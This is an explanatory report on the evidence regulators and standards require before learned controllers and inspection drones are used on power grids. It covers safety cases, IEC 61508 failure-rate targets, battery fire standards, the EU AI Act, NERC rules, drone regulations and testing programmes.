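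Suppose each of the 10 missed insulators has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the next inspection is five years away. Each has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of failing before then, so the utility should expect about two failures. Whether one of them causes a brief outage or a fire depends on the weather, the vegetation below and how quickly the protective relays disconnect the line.

Part of the remedy is to add a "not assessed" option to inspection records, alongside "sound" and "defective". An insulator that was out of focus, hidden behind the tower or never photographed should stay on the list for inspection.

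Inspecting more often helps, but less than it seems if the method stays the same. A second inspection may miss the same defects as the first, perhaps because the cracks are on a side that the drone never photographs. Varying the camera angle, or alternating between drone flights and human patrols, makes this less likely.

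## What standards, regulators and test programmes require as evidence

Before a utility puts a learned controller or an inspection drone into service, it usually has to persuade a regulator, an insurer, a fire department or its own management that the risk is acceptable. A proof may cover only one neural network on one grid, and a field trial may cover only one tower, so somebody has to show how the pieces of evidence fit together and where they leave gaps.

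### An assurance case for a battery

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for believing it and the evidence behind the argument. Since the 1990s, Britain has required operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to write a type of assurance case called a safety case. It introduced the requirement after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

Suppose a company wants a learned controller to decide when its grid battery charges. Its main claim might be that the battery will be no more likely to catch fire than it was under the old software. The argument is that a charging decision can cause a fire only by pushing cells into a dangerous state, and that a separate battery management system will disconnect them first. That argument needs four smaller claims:

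| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The battery management system disconnects cells at their limits, whatever the controller orders | Tests in which engineers deliberately order too much charge, discharge and current | Both systems use the same faulty sensor |
| The limits are strict enough for these cells | The manufacturer's cell tests, and a maximum charge that allows for errors in the estimate | Defective or aged cells fail inside the limits |
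| The controller seldom relies on this protection | A year's log of commands that the battery management system cut short | The year included no extreme prices or weather |
| The other claims remain true | A record of every software version, and a rule that updates trigger new tests | The supplier changes the software without telling the owner |

The right-hand column matters because people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

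The battery's case also covers only fire. A battery could satisfy every claim in the table and still disconnect when the grid needs it, so the owner needs a separate case for the frequency support it sells.

### Functional safety and the separate device

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to danger, for example when a battery management system disconnects an overheating cell. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard, engineers work out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk and then assign it one of four integrity levels, each with a target failure rate.

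| Integrity level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

The assessor has to be more independent at higher levels. A colleague who did not work on the design may assess a level 1 function, but level 4 requires a separate organisation.

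The calculated rates mainly reflect random hardware failures. For software, the standard instead requires engineers to write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, and review and test that code. This process suits learned components poorly. No identifiable part of a neural network implements a given requirement, so engineers have nothing to trace it to. A single run also executes almost all of the network's code, so a test can cover nearly every line with only one input. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI-based fault correction at levels 2 to 4.

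The usual approach is to keep the learned component out of the safety function and use a simple, separate device for it, much as the Simplex arrangement does for drones. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published through the International Society of Automation, describes earlier cases in which engineers wrapped complex digital controllers in a logic device simple enough to test completely.

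The controller still affects safety even when a separate device protects the battery. Suppose a battery management system fails one time in 200 when needed. If the old software drove a cell to its limit once in ten years, an unprotected overcharge would occur once in 2,000 years on average. If a learned controller drives a cell to its limit once a year, that interval falls to 200 years, even with the same safety device.

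ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, has a category for AI that lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. It also sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods can handle them. The report is guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it, and it sets no failure rates for learned components.

A separate device also needs a safe state to switch to, and a transmission grid has none. The approach therefore suits batteries better than it suits a policy that switches power lines.

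### How many hours without a failure

Operators could also try to show a low failure rate by experience alone. The calculation used earlier for battery fires also works for hours of operation. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the number of failures per hour is

−ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The target for level 2 is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a system meets it takes about 3 million hours of testing without such a failure, which is 342 years for a single unit, or 3,000 hours (125 days) for each of 1,000 units. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Level 3 takes ten times as long.

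A controller also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that averages exactly one failure per million hours has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

The calculation for 1,000 units assumes that they are alike, independent and unchanged. Identical software makes them alike, but it also makes them fail together, so they are not independent. Suppose the controllers share a flaw that appears only in a severe heatwave, and the region has one every two years on average. A 125-day trial has about an 84% chance of missing such a heatwave, however many batteries take part. Adding units increases the operating hours without testing the controllers in a wider variety of weather, prices and grid faults.

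A software update can undo the argument because the hours were accumulated on the old version. If a supplier updates its controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours, so the fleet would need some 4,100 units to reach 3 million hours by the time the next update replaced that version. Engineers can carry over some of the evidence if they show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but this is difficult with a retrained network because every weight may have changed. It is much easier with a separate safety device that nobody updates.

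### Battery and fire standards

Battery standards rely more on analysis and destructive tests than on operating hours. According to the American Clean Power Association's *Hazard Mitigation for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), an industry group's fact sheet, designers typically follow IEC 60812. They list the ways each part can fail and rate each failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and change the design where that number is too high.

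A designer who ranks failures by multiplying their ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection may deal with a nuisance before a catastrophic failure. On the common scale of 1 to 10, a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is more frequent and harder to detect might score 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

UL 1973 is the product standard for batteries in energy storage systems, and UL 9540A is a test of how fire spreads after cells go into thermal runaway. The fire test provides good evidence about the size of a fire, but it can't show how often dispatch software will put cells in danger.

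NFPA 855, the American installation standard, also requires a hazard analysis of each site, which goes to the local authority that enforces the fire code. The analysis is usually a diagram with threats on the left, the accident in the middle and consequences on the right, separated by barriers such as alarms and ventilation. It includes only the main points of the manufacturer's failure analysis and gives no probabilities, so the local official can see that a cooling alarm exists but not how often it fails.

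The American Clean Power Association recommends updating the analysis whenever the installation changes, and covering construction and decommissioning, when safety systems may be off. This is sensible, given how many recorded failures happened early in a battery's life. But its fact sheet does not mention dispatch software, and an owner could easily treat a new charging policy as a business decision rather than a change to the installation.

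### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Its high-risk class includes AI used as "safety components" in the supply of electricity, according to the text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. They will also have to build in automatic logging and let the people in charge override or stop the system. Users will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. For electricity, suppliers assess their own systems and do not need outside approval, although national authorities can investigate afterwards.

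Suppliers will also have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports could begin to fill the gap in incident records, but a blackout that ends within hours might not count as irreversible.

These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A recital explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A utility might hesitate to retrain an old model if retraining could count as a significant change. Public authorities have until August 2030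 to bring their existing systems into line.

The Omnibus also redefined "safety component". An AI system now qualifies if its supplier's stated purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned battery controller is an optimiser, so its status depends on whether its failure would be dangerous. If a separate battery management system reliably prevents fires, the controller probably stays outside the high-risk class.

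In May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify AI systems. Its *Critical Infrastructure* lists examples that are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. Systems that forecast grid imbalance are not high-risk either, because the Commission sees no direct link between them and the harm, though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. An error can do serious damage indirectly, as in the earlier example of a wrong line rating, which hides an overload from every later check.

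According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft also limits the high-risk infrastructure category to AI systems used by organisations that the government has designated as "critical entities". A company that controls 50,000 home batteries of 4 kilowatts each can move 200 megawatts at once, but without that designation its software would fall outside the category.

The Act also lets suppliers exempt a listed system if they judge that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that ranks data or recommends a specific decision as doing more than preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects equipment can hardly be doing a minor task.

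### North American grid standards

Companies that own and operate the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's standards. Auditors check compliance, and violations can lead to fines. The reliability standards mostly specify what the grid and its operators must achieve, whatever software they use, but some do cover software. TOP-010, for example, requires a monitor that tells operators when their alarm program has failed, a monitor FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. The same rule would apply if the alarm program used AI, but because it only covers a program that stops, it would miss one that keeps running and ranks a serious alarm too low.

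Tom Alrich, who has written about the CIP security standards for years, writes in the Energy Central blog post *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they mostly predate generative AI and don't mention it. The standards apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. Alrich concludes that they don't cover a language model advising an authorised operator, because the operator takes the action. By that reasoning, CIP requires no evidence about the quality of the advice.

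The CIP-010 standard requires utilities to track software changes and check that the changes haven't weakened security controls. A retrained model could pass that check and still make worse decisions.

Alrich also describes specialists discussing how to extend the rules to let AI agents access control systems, as vetted and trained staff can. He opposes this because nobody can audit a language model completely or be sure they have fixed a fault in it, and he argues that the grid needs "100% certainty". No grid component meets that requirement, and relays and human operators fail too. His objection is stronger as a point about measurement, because engineers have failure rates for relays but no comparable figure for an agent deciding whether to open a circuit breaker.

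### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Inspecting a long power line by drone is far more practical if the drone can fly out of its pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under current US rules (Part 107), most commercial drones need an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do this. In November 2026 the FAA authorised one company's drone to fly from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

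The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would make drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight routine. It would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly below 400 feet without waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted. The final rule is legally due by 7 December 2026 and was still under White House review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

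The most disputed provision of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some airspace, away from airports and the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened this provision for comment in January, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

In the European Union, these flights generally fall into the "specific" category of a 2019 regulation. The operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, usually with a method called SORA, and the national aviation authority authorises the flight. For low-risk flights, operators can support many claims with their own declaration, while higher-risk flights need test evidence or independent validation. A declaration is enough for some flights that stay over a controlled area and within one or two kilometres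 of the pilot. The AI Act's detailed requirements don't apply directly to drones covered by aviation law, though the Omnibus lets countries permit real-world tests of AI in these drones.

Both sets of aviation rules address collisions and falling aircraft. They don't cover how well a drone inspects equipment, so an operator can comply fully with a drone that misses four out of ten cracked insulators.

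### Guidance, a test grid and a bright line

The joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies, introduced in the first section, covers some of what the binding rules leave out. It advises operators to understand an AI system's risks before adopting it, test the system, and keep people responsible for decisions. But the guidance is voluntary, sets no pass mark, and relies on operators to check their own compliance.

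Idaho National Laboratory wants to provide actual tests through a voluntary programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience (*TAIGR*, Huffman 2025). It is modelled on an existing programme that looks for security flaws in industrial equipment. At the first TAIGR workshop, many suppliers admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. A related project, AMARANTH, deals with the industry's concerns about AI safety and resilience.

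The laboratory has its own test grid, which can run at up to 138 kilovolts. Real inverters and relays trip at their actual settings, so tests there could expose errors that the AI and a digital twin have in common. The tests couldn't reproduce a cascading failure across a whole country, and a test of a few weeks provides little evidence about rare failures. In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups still had to develop their test procedures.

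*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* offers "bright-line criteria", a simple rule for deciding what AI may do. The briefing classifies uses by how critical the controlled system is, following NERC's levels. Tim Roxey, a former NERC security chief, did the research with a group of mostly equipment suppliers, and the briefing is not an official position of the society.

| System controlled | Generative AI | Conventional machine learning |
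|---|---|---|
| Highest impact | Guides the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Medium impact | Suggests actions to the operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest impact | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

At the highest and medium levels, both kinds of AI should undergo "red-teaming", in which testers imitate attackers. Generative AI also needs extensive testing. The briefing draws its line between these two levels, but because a person has to approve generative AI's actions at both, the practical boundary is between the medium level and the one below it.

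The briefing treats the two kinds of AI differently because conventional machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This makes tests repeatable, but a consistent output can still be wrong, as the verification studies showed. The briefing's own fictional incident also weakens the case for this distinction, because the error comes from a conventional model, the permitted kind, and a person makes the decision. The model overestimates how much power a charging station can safely draw, an AI assistant passes on the advice, an operator accepts it, and a local line disconnects.

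The rule is still useful for language-model agents, whose behaviour is harder to test, but nobody enforces it. The briefing recommends that regulators write it into law, and notes that their rules typically bind the companies that own equipment, not those that supply it.

### Binding certification or guidance

Past experience supports binding rules, which were the first recommendation of the official investigation into the 2003 blackout. A utility can save money by using a badly tested controller but does not pay the full cost of a blackout, so it has too little reason to test. Clear rules might even speed up adoption. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* warns that companies hesitate to invest when they don't know what regulators will accept.

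CSIS also blames slow adoption partly on a lack of standards, but it would start with voluntary ones. It proposes that NIST, the American standards institute, work with energy regulators and the industry to adapt its general AI risk framework to tasks such as load forecasting and fault detection. Utilities could then try new tools in test environments before using them widely.

The best argument for guidance rather than certification is that no test is yet good enough to certify against. The EU passed its law and then had to delay it, partly because the standards were late. A certificate based on documents alone could give false confidence, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. If each certificate covered a single software version, suppliers might also put off fixing known faults to avoid another assessment.

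That argument applies to the learned controller but not to everything around it. Regulators could already require a separate safety device, with its own sensors, that passes tests at its limits. They could also require owners to measure the frequency response they sell, suppliers to announce every update, and companies to report the software details that incident records now lack. An inspector can check all of this without understanding a neural network, and the reports would supply the failure data that a later certification scheme would need.

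Guidance is a reasonable way to govern the controller itself for now, provided that the separate device can contain the controller's mistakes. This is easiest to achieve in a battery plant. A policy that switches transmission lines has no such device behind it, so there is a much stronger case for keeping it advisory, or within narrow limits that people have approved, until somebody develops a test that predicts how it will behave.
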